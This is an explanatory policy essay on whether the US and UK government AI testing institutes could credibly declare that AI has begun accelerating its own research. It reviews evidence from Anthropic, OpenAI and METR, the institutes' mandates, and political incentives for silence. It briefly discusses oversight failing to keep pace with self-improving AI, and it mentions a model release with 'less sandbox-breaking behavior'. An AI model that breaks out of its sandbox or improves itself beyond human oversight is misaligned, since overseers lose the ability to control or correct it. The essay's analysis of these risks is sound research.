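# Whether US and UK government AI institutes could announce that AI has begun to speed up its own development

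## What would be announced, and who could announce it

The United States and the United Kingdom each have a government institute that tests the most capable AI models. The American one is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in Washington; the British one is the AI Security Institute (AISI) in London. Both started out as "safety" institutes, and in 2025 both got new names and new instructions from governments that wanted AI to bring innovation and growth. If AI systems begin to speed up the research that produces better AI systems, these are the obvious public bodies to tell everyone else. Whether they could do it credibly is less obvious. (A credible statement, in the sense meant here, is one that should change a reasonable listener's mind, given what the speaker stood to gain or lose by making it.)

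### From writing code to building a successor

AI research automation means AI systems doing AI research and engineering that people used to do. It comes in degrees. At the low end, a researcher decides what to try and a model writes some of the code. Further along, the researcher describes a goal in a sentence or two, and the model writes the code, runs the experiment, fixes what breaks and reports back. At the far end, AI systems build more capable successors with little or no human involvement, and those successors do the same. This is called recursive self-improvement (RSI).

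The research organisation Epoch AI has proposed a numbered version of this scale, similar to the levels for self-driving cars. At AL0, AI plays no part. The next levels cover assistance and then collaboration. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it does most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At AL5, nobody needs to step in.

Some companies count any feedback from AI into the making of AI as recursive self-improvement, while others keep the term for the fully autonomous kind, according to *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?*, an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times. The Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the reporters that on the loose definition it began years ago, since people have long used one generation of models to write code for the next. On the strict definition, there is no known example. *Recursive Self-Improvement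 and Automated AI Research and Development*, a 2026 paper by Sarma, Steratore and colleagues for the think tank RAND, found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. If an official announced "recursive self-improvement" without saying which definition she meant, she could be describing either a practice that is years old or a major new development.

Then there is self-acceleration: AI progress running measurably faster because AI does part of the research. This isn't a rung on the scale. It is an effect on speed, and it can show up well below the top, while people still make all the important decisions. It can also fail to show up when you'd expect it. Suppose AI makes a share *f* of the work go *s* times faster and leaves the rest alone. The whole then goes

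1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Put in half the work at twelve times the speed, and the total comes out at about 1.85, because the other half still takes as long as it ever did. (This assumes that the two halves can't overlap and that nobody rearranges the work, so treat it as an illustration.) OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) has the same point in words: as automation proceeds, the tasks that are hardest to automate eat up more of the researchers' effort and become the bottleneck. Computing power is another limit.

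### Measurements, warnings and declarations

An institute with something to say about all this could say it in quite different ways. Here are three invented sentences:

- A measurement: "In our tests, the model completed 40% of a set of research tasks that take a skilled engineer two days."
- A warning: "If current trends continue, AI systems may take over most AI research before governments have any way of overseeing it."
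- A declaration: "AI now makes research at one or more developers at least twice as fast as it would otherwise be, which passes the threshold we published in March."

A measurement is a test result. Other people can rerun the test, and the institute needn't tell anyone what to conclude from it. A warning is the institute's own conclusion about something that may happen, so it's hard to show that the institute was wrong. AISI warned the prime minister about the growing risks on 30 November 2026, in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026).

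A declaration is a claim that AI has already crossed a named threshold. To make one, the institute needs a threshold, evidence that bears on it, and the willingness to be wrong in public. A declaration also prompts people to ask what the government plans to do. The first two kinds of announcement can be fully candid and still leave a listener unsure whether AI has begun to speed up its own development.

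### Where the evidence stood in late 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published the best-known figure in September. By its count, Claude led about 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, describes the method. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into a tree of 542 nodes, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader placed it on the AL scale. The grader rated more than 90% of the work at collaboration or higher, and none of it at full autonomy.

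Claude itself did the research behind the estimate that it does 26% of the research work. That doesn't necessarily make the figure wrong, but outsiders can't rerun the exercise. A share of work also isn't enough by itself to work out how much faster the company is moving.

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, claimed on 6 September that it now had an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Its goal for March 2028 is a full "AI researcher". By mid-August, the research organisation was running 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour (an agent being a model that works through a task on its own over many steps). But the same post reported that people had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, that high-level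 planning made up a tiny fraction of what the agents produced, and that people still set the priorities. Researchers were also running more experiments each, but OpenAI noted that its available computing power had grown a good deal over the same period, which makes it harder to attribute the increase to the agents. It called its measurements "still preliminary".

Neither of those is a figure for self-acceleration. Anthropic produces one because its safety rules include a threshold for it. Through September, the company held that the threshold was some way off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, described the model's effect on the pace of internal research as "in line with current trends". Later that month, the company reported no sustained twofold acceleration with Claude Opus 5.5.

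METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks on Anthropic's internal data at the company's invitation and published the assessment on 5 November. Its central estimate is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025. On Anthropic's own index of benchmark scores, the factor was 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the change. It attributed perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI, but said this number was very uncertain.

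If the old pace is 1 and the new one is 1.9, the gain is 0.9, and 80% of that is about 0.7. On this crude reading, AI was adding about eight months of old-style progress to each year. That would be self-acceleration in the ordinary sense, though with people still in charge throughout, since METR found that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers. Reuters noted in CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* that the models couldn't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on their own.

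How solid is 1.9? Not very, though it would take some effort to argue it down to 1. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, gives the spread: from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 once other developers' models go into the calculation. The tasks behind the index have clear right answers, which much real research doesn't. The baseline may have been unusually slow too, a caveat of METR's that Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) passes on. There was also a far more dramatic number to be had. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic's staff guessed that the newest internal model made them around twelve times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, rightly I think one should say, since people answered with little effort and one person's speed isn't the company's. (The sum with the two halves shows how far apart those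 can be.)

A few days later, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 and again judged that its research-automation threshold had not been crossed. Zvi Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, objected in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*. He allowed that METR's estimate concerned a newer internal model than the one on sale, but thought the two were close enough that the company couldn't be confident in its answer. In another post, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, he quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who compared her colleagues' report with Anthropic's rules and concluded that the "dramatic acceleration" threshold looked already crossed. So informed people had a published threshold and a fresh estimate, and still disagreed about whether the estimate met the threshold. Any government institute that wanted to make a declaration would face the same disagreement.

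The threshold also changes. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, includes an updated threshold for the automation of AI research. In May, METR (2026) had already concluded that the February risk report didn't adequately support its conclusion on automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey. METR also said that the public August report "overall understates" the acceleration under way, as the Associated Press reported in KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

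All of these numbers come from the developers. Even METR worked from data that Anthropic chose to share, and Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. He argued that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other developers how to go faster. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) prints his defence in full. He promised that the company would release its own analysis within weeks, including where it stands against its thresholds. The risk of helping other developers go faster is a real difficulty, and a government institute would face it too.

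The institutes could not rely on public tests alone. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* concedes that benchmarks can show what a model can do but not how much AI is speeding up AI development, which requires evidence from inside the companies. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, complains that what the public knows depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" by the developers. It adds that an extreme runaway scenario may be hard to detect or to rule out in advance.

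### The two institutes

Both institutes date from November 2023, when the British government hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Rishi Sunak's government turned a taskforce that it had set up earlier that year into the AI Safety Institute, and the Biden administration announced a US AI Safety Institute in the same week. London renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Washington renamed its own the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June, and changed the name again in autumn 2026, to CAISSI. ("CAISI" serves for the American body throughout.)

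Neither institute is independent of government. AISI is a research organisation inside the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which also promotes the technology sector. CAISI is part of the US Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. CAISI also had a weak legal basis. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* listed "formal authorization for US CAISI" among the things that AI safety advocates should ask Congress for.

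Staff at both institutes routinely test what models can do in areas where misuse could cause serious harm, especially hacking and the making of biological or chemical weapons. AISI also studies how well developers' safeguards hold up and how far models can act on their own. It was one of three outside bodies that tested Anthropic's newest model before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). AISI had found that the length of hacking task a model can finish unaided was doubling every eight months, but by February 2026 its estimate was under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

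That is a good measurement of how quickly capability is growing, but it can't show why. Models' hacking skills might improve faster because AI is doing the research or because companies have spent more on chips, and the test results would look the same either way. To tell the difference, an institute would need roughly what METR had: training records, scores for unreleased models, and interviews with staff.

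Either institute would have to ask for developers' cooperation, because developers deal with both by voluntary agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first American agreements in August 2024. A company that dislikes what the testers do with its confidential information can share less next time. Even after AISI's warning, the British prime minister "asked" the companies to be transparent and offered them AISI's help with evaluation, according to 10 Downing Street's release *We need to draw a line in the sand*.

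### What an announcement could set off

That release also gives some idea of what official statements can do. In response to a warning, Andy Burnham created a cabinet committee on AI, which he chairs, and promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027. He wants an international agreement there, a "Manchester Compact". A declaration by the government's own experts that a threshold had been crossed would put more pressure on ministers. Those who did not change course would have to explain why, and legislators, courts and rival parties could cite the declaration against them.

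Some governments have a reason not to want such an announcement. Donald Trump's administration has encouraged AI companies to police themselves. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down, Trump and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed. If an American institute announced that AI had begun to speed up its own development, it would give evidence to supporters of a slowdown that the president opposes.

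An announcement would also move financial markets. The industry has spent hundreds of billions of dollars on computing infrastructure, and ordinary shareholders now have a direct stake in the developers. The German investor page *Anthropic Aktie* reports that Anthropic's shares have traded on Nasdaq since 19 November, after an offering that raised $81.3 billion. It isn't clear which way an announcement would push prices, because investors might expect either better products or regulation to come sooner. Officials would have to consider who knew about the announcement beforehand.

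The effect on competition with China is the hardest to predict, and what follows is inference. If the US made the announcement, it would in effect be telling Beijing that American companies had found a way to use their lead in AI to extend it. Chinese leaders could respond by putting more money into their own developers, and politicians in Washington could tighten the limits on selling advanced chips to China or refuse any slowdown. But the announcement could also help bring about a slowdown, because two governments are unlikely to negotiate over a danger that neither has officially said exists. Anthropic has said that it would slow or pause its work if its global competitors verifiably did the same. Given this range of outcomes, a cautious official might prefer to publish another test result instead.

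## What the two governments told their institutes to do

If an official at one of the institutes had good evidence that AI was speeding up its own development, she would first want to know whether announcing it was part of her job, and only then worry about markets or China. That depends on her institute's mandate, meaning what the government has told it to do, whether in laws, orders, plans or ministerial statements.

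The main texts date from the first seven months of 2025. For CAISI, they are a statement by the commerce secretary and a plan from the White House. For AISI, they are a press release, a written statement to Parliament and a letter to the chair of a parliamentary committee. None of them is a law, so the people who issued them, or their successors, can replace them without a legislature's approval. Some bills in Congress would change that for CAISI. None of the texts mentions AI that does AI research.

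### Lutnick's six tasks

Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, announced in June 2025 that he was turning the AI Safety Institute into CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had long been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" in commercial AI while making sure the systems stayed secure.

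Asking one body to "evaluate and enhance" is awkward because the second task gives it an interest in the results of the first. Its evaluations may still be perfectly good, but anyone who hears it report an improvement will want to know more about the finding.

The department then lists six tasks. CAISI is to:

1. develop guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and help industry write voluntary standards;
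2. sign voluntary agreements with developers, and "lead unclassified evaluations" of capabilities that may threaten national security;
3. assess American and adversary AI systems, the adoption of foreign ones, and the state of international competition;
4. look for backdoors and malign foreign influence in adversaries' systems;
5. coordinate testing with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies;
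6. represent American interests abroad, where it should "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments and secure US dominance of AI standards.

CAISI is also meant to be industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, so the companies it tests are something like its customers.

For the second task, the department wants CAISI to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The "such as" leaves the list open, but "demonstrable" is harder to interpret. If a model breaks into a test network, the testers have demonstrated a risk. CAISI could perhaps demonstrate that AI is speeding up its own development, as METR tried to do at Anthropic. But most of the danger is in what might follow, when oversight can't keep pace with successors that nobody has built yet, and nobody can demonstrate that in advance. A measurement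 would therefore fit this task fairly well, while a warning would fit badly. Whether a declaration would fit depends on whether the speed-up itself counts as the risk.

Since the evaluations are "unclassified", secrecy law alone wouldn't keep the results from the public. Lutnick gave CAISI six tasks, using verbs like "develop", "assist", "lead" and "coordinate". None of them is to tell the public what it finds, though he didn't forbid that either.

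### Seventeen mentions in the Action Plan

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), published on 23 July, is longer and much more detailed. It starts from the premise that the United States is in a race for "global dominance" in AI and has to win. In slides for its advisory committee, NIST (2026) counted more than 90 recommended actions, over 25 of which name NIST. CAISI is named in 17 of the bullet points, one of which appears twice with identical wording.

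These are formally recommendations, but in practice CAISI follows them. In the slides, NIST matched its projects with phrases from the plan. CAISI also announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the parties had renegotiated earlier partnerships to reflect the plan and the commerce secretary's directives.

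CAISI's most substantial job in the plan is to "evaluate frontier AI systems for national security risks", in partnership with the developers and with help from agencies that know about weapons and hacking. ("Frontier" systems are the most capable ones.) The White House reasons that because America is ahead, adversaries will probably soon have whatever dangerous capabilities American models have now. The administration therefore wants CAISI to look hard for dangers in American products, to learn what to expect from abroad. It also wants CAISI to keep its tests up to date, and it tells federal agencies to prioritize recruiting leading AI researchers.

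The US government gave CAISI several directions about foreign AI. CAISI should study Chinese models for "alignment with Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship" and, "as appropriate, publish" the results. It should look for vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems and, as part of that work, assess American and adversary capabilities and the international competition. It should also work with the intelligence agencies and others to "collect, and distribute intelligence" on foreign frontier projects.

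CAISI also does a good deal of standards work. It helps publish guidelines that federal agencies can use to run their own evaluations, write security standards for sensitive data centres, and advise the intelligence agencies on a standard of their own. It convenes a meeting on evaluation methods at least twice a year and helps American developers protect their technology from hackers and disloyal insiders. It also takes part in a research programme, led by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, on understanding and controlling AI systems, whose inner workings the White House concedes are "poorly understood".

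The US government told CAISI to work with industry so that the teams that handle cyberattacks are also ready for AI failures. Raunak and Cihon (2026) took up this direction in May slides titled *AI Incident Management*. By mid-November, NIST was listing a new CAISI publication on incident readiness in "training and evaluation", which extends the work to developers' own operations, where any automation of AI research would happen. Self-acceleration isn't an incident, though, because it can occur without anything going wrong.

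The best-known direction about risk doesn't name CAISI. The White House told the Commerce Department to have NIST revise the AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, and "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* points out that the framework doesn't specifically mention misinformation, but the direction is still a clear case of the White House telling a measurement agency which subjects to leave out. Eight months later, NIST still listed the revised framework as forthcoming.

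In May 2026, NIST dropped the word "Safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 outside organisations. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* traces the new name and scope to the plan's recommendation of a consortium that would "promote the development of AI". The subject matter changed less than the new name suggests, since the consortium kept task groups on risks and impacts and on chemical and biological security.

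The White House gives CAISI a role in publishing guidelines and a standard, but it mentions publishing test results only once, in the direction on Chinese models and censorship. For American models, it mentions evaluation and partnership but neither says who should see the results nor forbids publishing them. It asks a new hub in the Department of Labor to "produce recurring analyses" of AI's effect on jobs, but requests no similar reporting on AI's effect on AI research.

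### Where a finding about self-acceleration could go

The Action Plan doesn't discuss AI that automates AI research. The closest it comes is a section on science, where the White House notes that models show promise in "formulating hypotheses and designing experiments" and recommends funding automated laboratories. The section lists engineering, materials science, chemistry, biology and neuroscience as example fields, but not AI, and it treats automated research as something to expand.

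CAISI would therefore have to put any finding about self-acceleration under a direction written for another purpose, most obviously national security testing. The plan refers to novel risks "in areas such as" cyberattacks and weapons, so this list is also open, and CAISI could argue that a developer whose AI was rapidly improving its successors posed a security problem. CAISI would have to make that argument itself, since nobody has made it yet.

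A finding that AI is speeding up its own development fits more easily under the direction to assess "the state of international AI competition". If American developers are gaining extra months of progress every year because their models do part of the research, and Chinese developers aren't, few facts about the competition would be more important. A speed-up at a Chinese developer would fit too, and would also belong with the intelligence on foreign projects. But CAISI would then be reporting on who is winning, and the same estimate that worries METR could appear in its assessment as good news.

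The White House also told NIST to launch projects in particular industries, "e.g., in healthcare, energy, and agriculture", and to measure "how much AI increases productivity at realistic tasks" there. Measuring the same thing in AI research would come close to showing whether AI is speeding up its own development. A productivity figure for individual tasks wouldn't be enough by itself, but it would be a start, and it would come from an agency that specializes in measurement. NIST has chosen other fields, however. According to the March slides, it was designing pilot projects in manufacturing and cybersecurity and arranging discussions about healthcare, education and finance.

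The White House also says in the introduction that the country must "monitor for emerging and unforeseen risks from AI". AI speeding up its own development is surely an emerging risk, though no longer an unforeseen one. But the sentence names no agency, and none of the recommended actions explicitly assigns the monitoring to anyone.

CAISI already has some of the means to detect self-acceleration. According to NIST, it runs automated tests of software engineering, general reasoning and mathematics, which are at least related to AI research. It has cooperation agreements with METR, RAND and many others, some of which give it proprietary data for tracking how AI spreads through the economy. But it tends to share what it learns from developers' models with few people. Its agreements with developers provide for "confidential sharing of evaluation results", so that the companies can improve their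 safeguards. A task force of federal agencies, chaired by CAISI, passes findings to partners in the national security community. In its May release, NIST says one purpose of the new agreements is a "clear understanding in government" of what AI can do. An official could meet all of these aims by telling the developer and the White House about self-acceleration, without telling the public.

(Nor is CAISI the only tester in Washington any more: under an executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency evaluates new models against a secret benchmark, as heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* reports.)

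### Five priorities and a new word

Plans tend to list everything. What an agency puts on its first slide is often a better guide to what it thinks its superiors care about. On 27 March 2026, NIST presented its AI work to its advisory committee, and the slide that introduced CAISI gave five focus areas:

- support the spread and adoption of AI throughout the US economy;
- shape the international environment to support the adoption of American AI;
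- track the competition between the US and China;
- support the secure deployment of American AI;
- protect American AI from adversaries.

Two of the five are about adoption, and two are about security, meaning keeping American AI safe from other people. The five don't include telling anyone about dangers from American AI or finding out what the most capable models can do, although a later slide gives the latter as the goal of CAISI's testing. CAISI could announce self-acceleration as part of tracking the competition with China or, on a generous reading, as part of secure deployment. The slides ended with questions for the committee, including which areas of AI it would like to hear about that NIST hadn't covered. That gave members a chance to raise the automation of AI research.

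Six months later, on 29 September 2026, Donald Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence" the federal government's preferred term for AI (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). Agencies must use "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in their reports, websites and public communications, as far as the law permits, and the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the older terms (full text in the Hindustan Times, *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*). The order's stated reason is that the new term better captures the technology's "promise, potential, and rapidly advancing capabilities". The newspaper describes the purpose as improving the public's increasingly negative view of AI.

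For now, Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* explains, "Super Intelligence" in the order means whatever federal law already calls artificial intelligence. That is roughly a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. The order doesn't set a new standard that a system must reach, so a spam filter would seem to qualify. Researchers use the term for AI that is better than people at every conceivable task, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'* (2026) predicted some confusion.

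The confusion would be serious in a declaration. Under the order, CAISI would have to write something like "SI now makes SI research twice as fast". A researcher who took "SI" in its usual sense would think that a machine which surpasses people at everything was now improving itself, but under the order's definition the sentence could be about coding assistants. Some readers would panic, and others would dismiss it as branding. CAISI would need to define its terms carefully to avoid this. Even then, the legal definition might change, because the order also tells the president's science adviser to propose a new one and to assess whether it should go further than the present one. The meaning of a threshold written in terms of "SI" could therefore change after CAISI published it and before a model reached it.

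CAISI's name changed too. Its web page now gives the full name as NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The new name adds "Advancing" and puts innovation before standards, reversing the order in the 2025 name. This may mean very little, since the acronym also had to be pronounceable.

The list of tasks on that page is Lutnick's list from June 2025, almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". In late November 2026, NIST still gave the risks that CAISI should focus on as "cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", although the figures from Anthropic, OpenAI and METR had all come out in the 17 months between the two versions.

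### Britain: security for the sake of growth

The British government began with growth and fitted the institute in afterwards. In January 2025 it launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan (no relation to the American plan, despite the name). Ministers described its aim as "one of the biggest clusters of AI innovation in the world", with a new era of prosperity to follow. On 14 February the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, went to the Munich Security Conference and renamed the AI Safety Institute. The press release, the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, has both aims in its title. (The Plan for Change was the government's general programme.)

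How is security supposed to produce growth? Kyle and his department gave two answers within ten days, and they pull in different directions.

The press release says the institute will "boost public confidence in AI", which will lead people and firms to use more of it and the economy to grow. In the written statement of 24 February, the UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), Kyle instead ties growth directly to the danger, writing that none of the prosperity AI could bring is possible "unless we can mitigate the risks". Kyle (2025) made the same argument that day in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons committee on science and technology.

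Suppose that AISI found good evidence of self-acceleration. The finding would be unwelcome in the short run if AISI's purpose is to give people confidence, although in the long run an institute that never reported bad news wouldn't reassure anybody. If its purpose is to help the government reduce the risks so that growth can go ahead, ministers need the finding as soon as possible, because they can't act on a risk they don't know about. An AISI official could quote either text to support what she wanted to do, and a minister who disagreed with her could do the same.

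Kyle, the minister responsible for the institute, also used the occasion to announce an agreement with Anthropic on public services and scientific research. The government's new Sovereign AI unit had arranged the agreement, and the government hoped for more like it with leading AI companies, as a step towards "turbocharging productivity". In the same press release, Dario Amodei of Anthropic promised to keep working with AISI on evaluations. Anthropic therefore appeared both as a company whose models AISI tests and as a partner whose products should help to make the country richer.

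### What Kyle dropped and what he kept

Besides removing the word "safety" from AISI's name, Kyle dropped two subjects, bias and freedom of speech. According to the press release, AISI "will not focus" on them, and he told Onwurah that other programmes in his department were dealing with them. In the later written statement, he described the new name as a better reflection of priorities that the team had "always focussed on". It isn't entirely clear from this whether he narrowed the remit or only described it more accurately.

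Kyle said the institute's work "won't change", and Ian Hogarth, its chair, agreed that the focus had been on security from the start. But AISI did gain a new team on criminal misuse, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on problems such as AI-generated images of child sexual abuse. The press release also emphasised AISI's ties to defence and intelligence bodies. Still, Kyle's claim looks about right for the work that bears on self-acceleration, since AISI has kept studying how far models can act on their own.

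The change of emphasis could still matter. "Security" usually suggests an attacker, and in nearly all of Kyle's examples somebody uses AI to make a weapon, break into a network or commit fraud. But a well-meaning company can bring about self-acceleration in the ordinary course of business, with no attacker involved.

Kyle did leave room for that kind of risk, and the British texts go further on it than the American ones. In both the statement and the letter, he cited the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them. He added that nobody yet knew the full extent of these risks, that the country must not ignore them, and, in the statement, that AISI would be "critical to this mission". Recursive self-improvement would be a clear example of a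 risk from the models themselves. The nearest American equivalent, the Action Plan's line about emerging and unforeseen risks, doesn't mention CAISI.

Kyle also "instructed" AISI to take a leading role in testing models "wherever they come from, open or closed". He praised American companies for taking security seriously and said that Britain had to examine all models anyway. AISI therefore has no reason to treat a finding about an American developer differently from one about a Chinese developer. (It is a good deal easier for London to be even-handed about this, as nearly all the leading developers are somebody else's national champions.)

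Kyle was less generous about who should hear the findings. AISI's evidence is to "help policymakers" keep the country safe, and Britain will share the research with its allies. He promised to update both Houses of Parliament on the institute's work himself, but he gave AISI no duty to report to Parliament directly and didn't mention the public as an audience. He did, however, pass one worrying measurement on to Parliament in general terms. In his letter to Onwurah, he wrote that there had been "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the capabilities most relevant to national security.

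The table sets out what each text means for an institute that wants to announce self-acceleration.

| Text | What the institute must do | What it may do | What the text leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Department of Commerce statement, June 2025 | Test for "demonstrable risks"; assist industry; oppose burdensome foreign regulation | Measure a speed-up, if it counts as a demonstrable risk | Whether to publish any results |
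| White House Action Plan, July 2025 | Evaluate frontier models with their developers; assess foreign AI | Treat self-acceleration as a matter of national security or of competition | AI research automation; publication of results on American models |
| NIST focus areas, March 2026 | Support adoption; track competition with China; protect American AI | Report a speed-up as part of the competition | Any role in warning the public |
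| Vocabulary order, September 2026 | Write "Super Intelligence" in place of "AI" | Define its own terms and thresholds | How to tell present systems from AI that surpasses people |
| UK government press release, 14 February 2025 | Study the most serious risks; build public confidence | Study self-acceleration as a serious risk | What to do when a finding would reduce confidence |
| UK Parliament statement and Kyle's letter, 24 February 2025 | Test models from any country; give policymakers evidence | Investigate risks "from the models themselves" | Whether AISI may make a declaration itself or must leave it to ministers |

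## The case that these mandates discourage a declaration

None of these texts forbids an institute from announcing that AI is speeding up its own development. People who distrust the arrangement think no ban was needed, because the White House wants America to win the AI race and the British government wants growth from the AI industry. An institute that declared self-acceleration would give people who want to slow the race an argument for doing so. Its officials could expect to suffer consequences for that, and much milder ones, or none, for keeping quiet.

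The critics who come closest to this argument were mostly talking about other findings. In November 2026, the Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared the centre's findings could be "altered or muted in deference to the tech industry". Others thought being closer to the president might bring CAISI more prominence and perhaps more money. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, said the administration was framing model safety as a national security matter that needs executive discretion and secrecy. He thought decisions of "immense public consequence" called for a public explanation, and that the public wasn't getting one.

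CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose main mission is to create the conditions for economic growth. Some members of Congress worry that this mission could put the department at odds with an office that looks for dangers. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, lawmakers have for this reason discussed moving CAISI to the Department of Energy, War or State. In Britain, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big technology companies, raised a similar worry when AISI was renamed. Khlaaf (2025), who had military uses of AI in mind, warned against "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give AI systems a "clean chit" before they were ready, and wanted evaluation insulated from partnerships with industry.

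Extending these critics' argument to self-acceleration requires an inference, but it seems a fair one. If testers find that a model helps hackers, the developer can improve the safeguards and carry on. But the obvious remedy for a finding that AI is making AI research much faster is to slow down, which is what the institute's superiors least want to do.

### When it pays to speak

Suppose an official must decide whether to declare that AI has passed some threshold, and she thinks the probability that it has is *p*. If she declares it and is right, she gains *B*, because governments can act in time and her institute gets the credit. If she declares it and is wrong, she loses *C*, mostly in reputation. In both cases she also suffers political harm *K*, which might mean an angry minister, a smaller budget or the loss of her job. If she says nothing, she gains and loses nothing.

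On average, speaking is then worth *pB* − (1 − *p*)*C* − *K* to her, and this is above zero only if

*p* > (*C* + *K*) / (*B* + *C*).

If *B* is 10, *C* is 5 and speaking has no political cost, she should speak once she is more than 33% sure. (These numbers are only illustrative, as nobody has measured any of this.) If *K* is 4, she has to be more than 60% sure, and if *K* is 8, more than 87%. Once *K* reaches 10, she should stay silent even if she is certain, whatever the value of *C*, because the political cost of speaking is then as large as the value of being right.

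Far less pressure than that would silence an official whose evidence is middling. Suppose the threshold is that a developer is improving its models at least twice as fast as it used to. An official who took METR's estimate of 1.9 for Anthropic at face value might put *p* at around 40%. (That treats METR's confidence interval loosely as a spread of probabilities and ignores its caveats.) At 40%, she should speak only if *K* is below 1. Political damage a tenth as large as the benefit would be enough to stop her.

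One objection to these numbers is that someone who would announce a historic threshold when only 34% sure arguably shouldn't be running a measurement institute. If a false alarm would ruin the institute's reputation, so that *C* is 20, the director needs to be more than 67% sure even before considering politics. An institute that stays silent at 60% may just be careful, and outsiders can't easily tell a large *C* from a large *K*.

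The other is that silence isn't always free. If AI had passed the threshold, and METR or a newspaper later showed that the institute had good reason to think so, its officials would look either incompetent or dishonest. Call that cost *D*. It goes into the bottom of the fraction, which becomes *B* + *C* + *D*, and the bar comes down:

| Political cost *K* | How sure she must be if silence is free | How sure she must be if *D* is 5 |
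|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 25% |
| 4 | 60% | 45% |
| 8 | 87% | 65% |
| 10 | can't be met | 75% |

So whether an official can ever afford to speak depends partly on whether anyone could catch her keeping quiet. (It also matters that *B* is what *she* gains. The public might gain a thousand times more from a timely declaration, but that doesn't enter her sum unless she cares about it, as many officials surely do.)

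### There is always another definition

The value of *p* depends on which threshold the official has in mind, and she can choose among many for self-acceleration. *p* is close to 1 on the loosest definition of recursive self-improvement, and was close to zero in late 2026 on the strictest. Even with a threshold as plain as "twice as fast", she could pick a method that puts AI safely below it, since METR's figure varied a good deal depending on the analysis.

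An official who wanted to avoid a declaration wouldn't have to lie. She could truthfully say, "We have seen no evidence of recursive self-improvement," and most people who heard it would probably take it as reassurance about the whole subject. If AI systems later did build a successor, she could ask whether people had really stayed out of it, whether the speed-up had lasted for a year, whether it had appeared at more than one developer, and whether extra computing power explained it. A good scientist would ask the same questions, so it would be hard to show that she was using them as an excuse.

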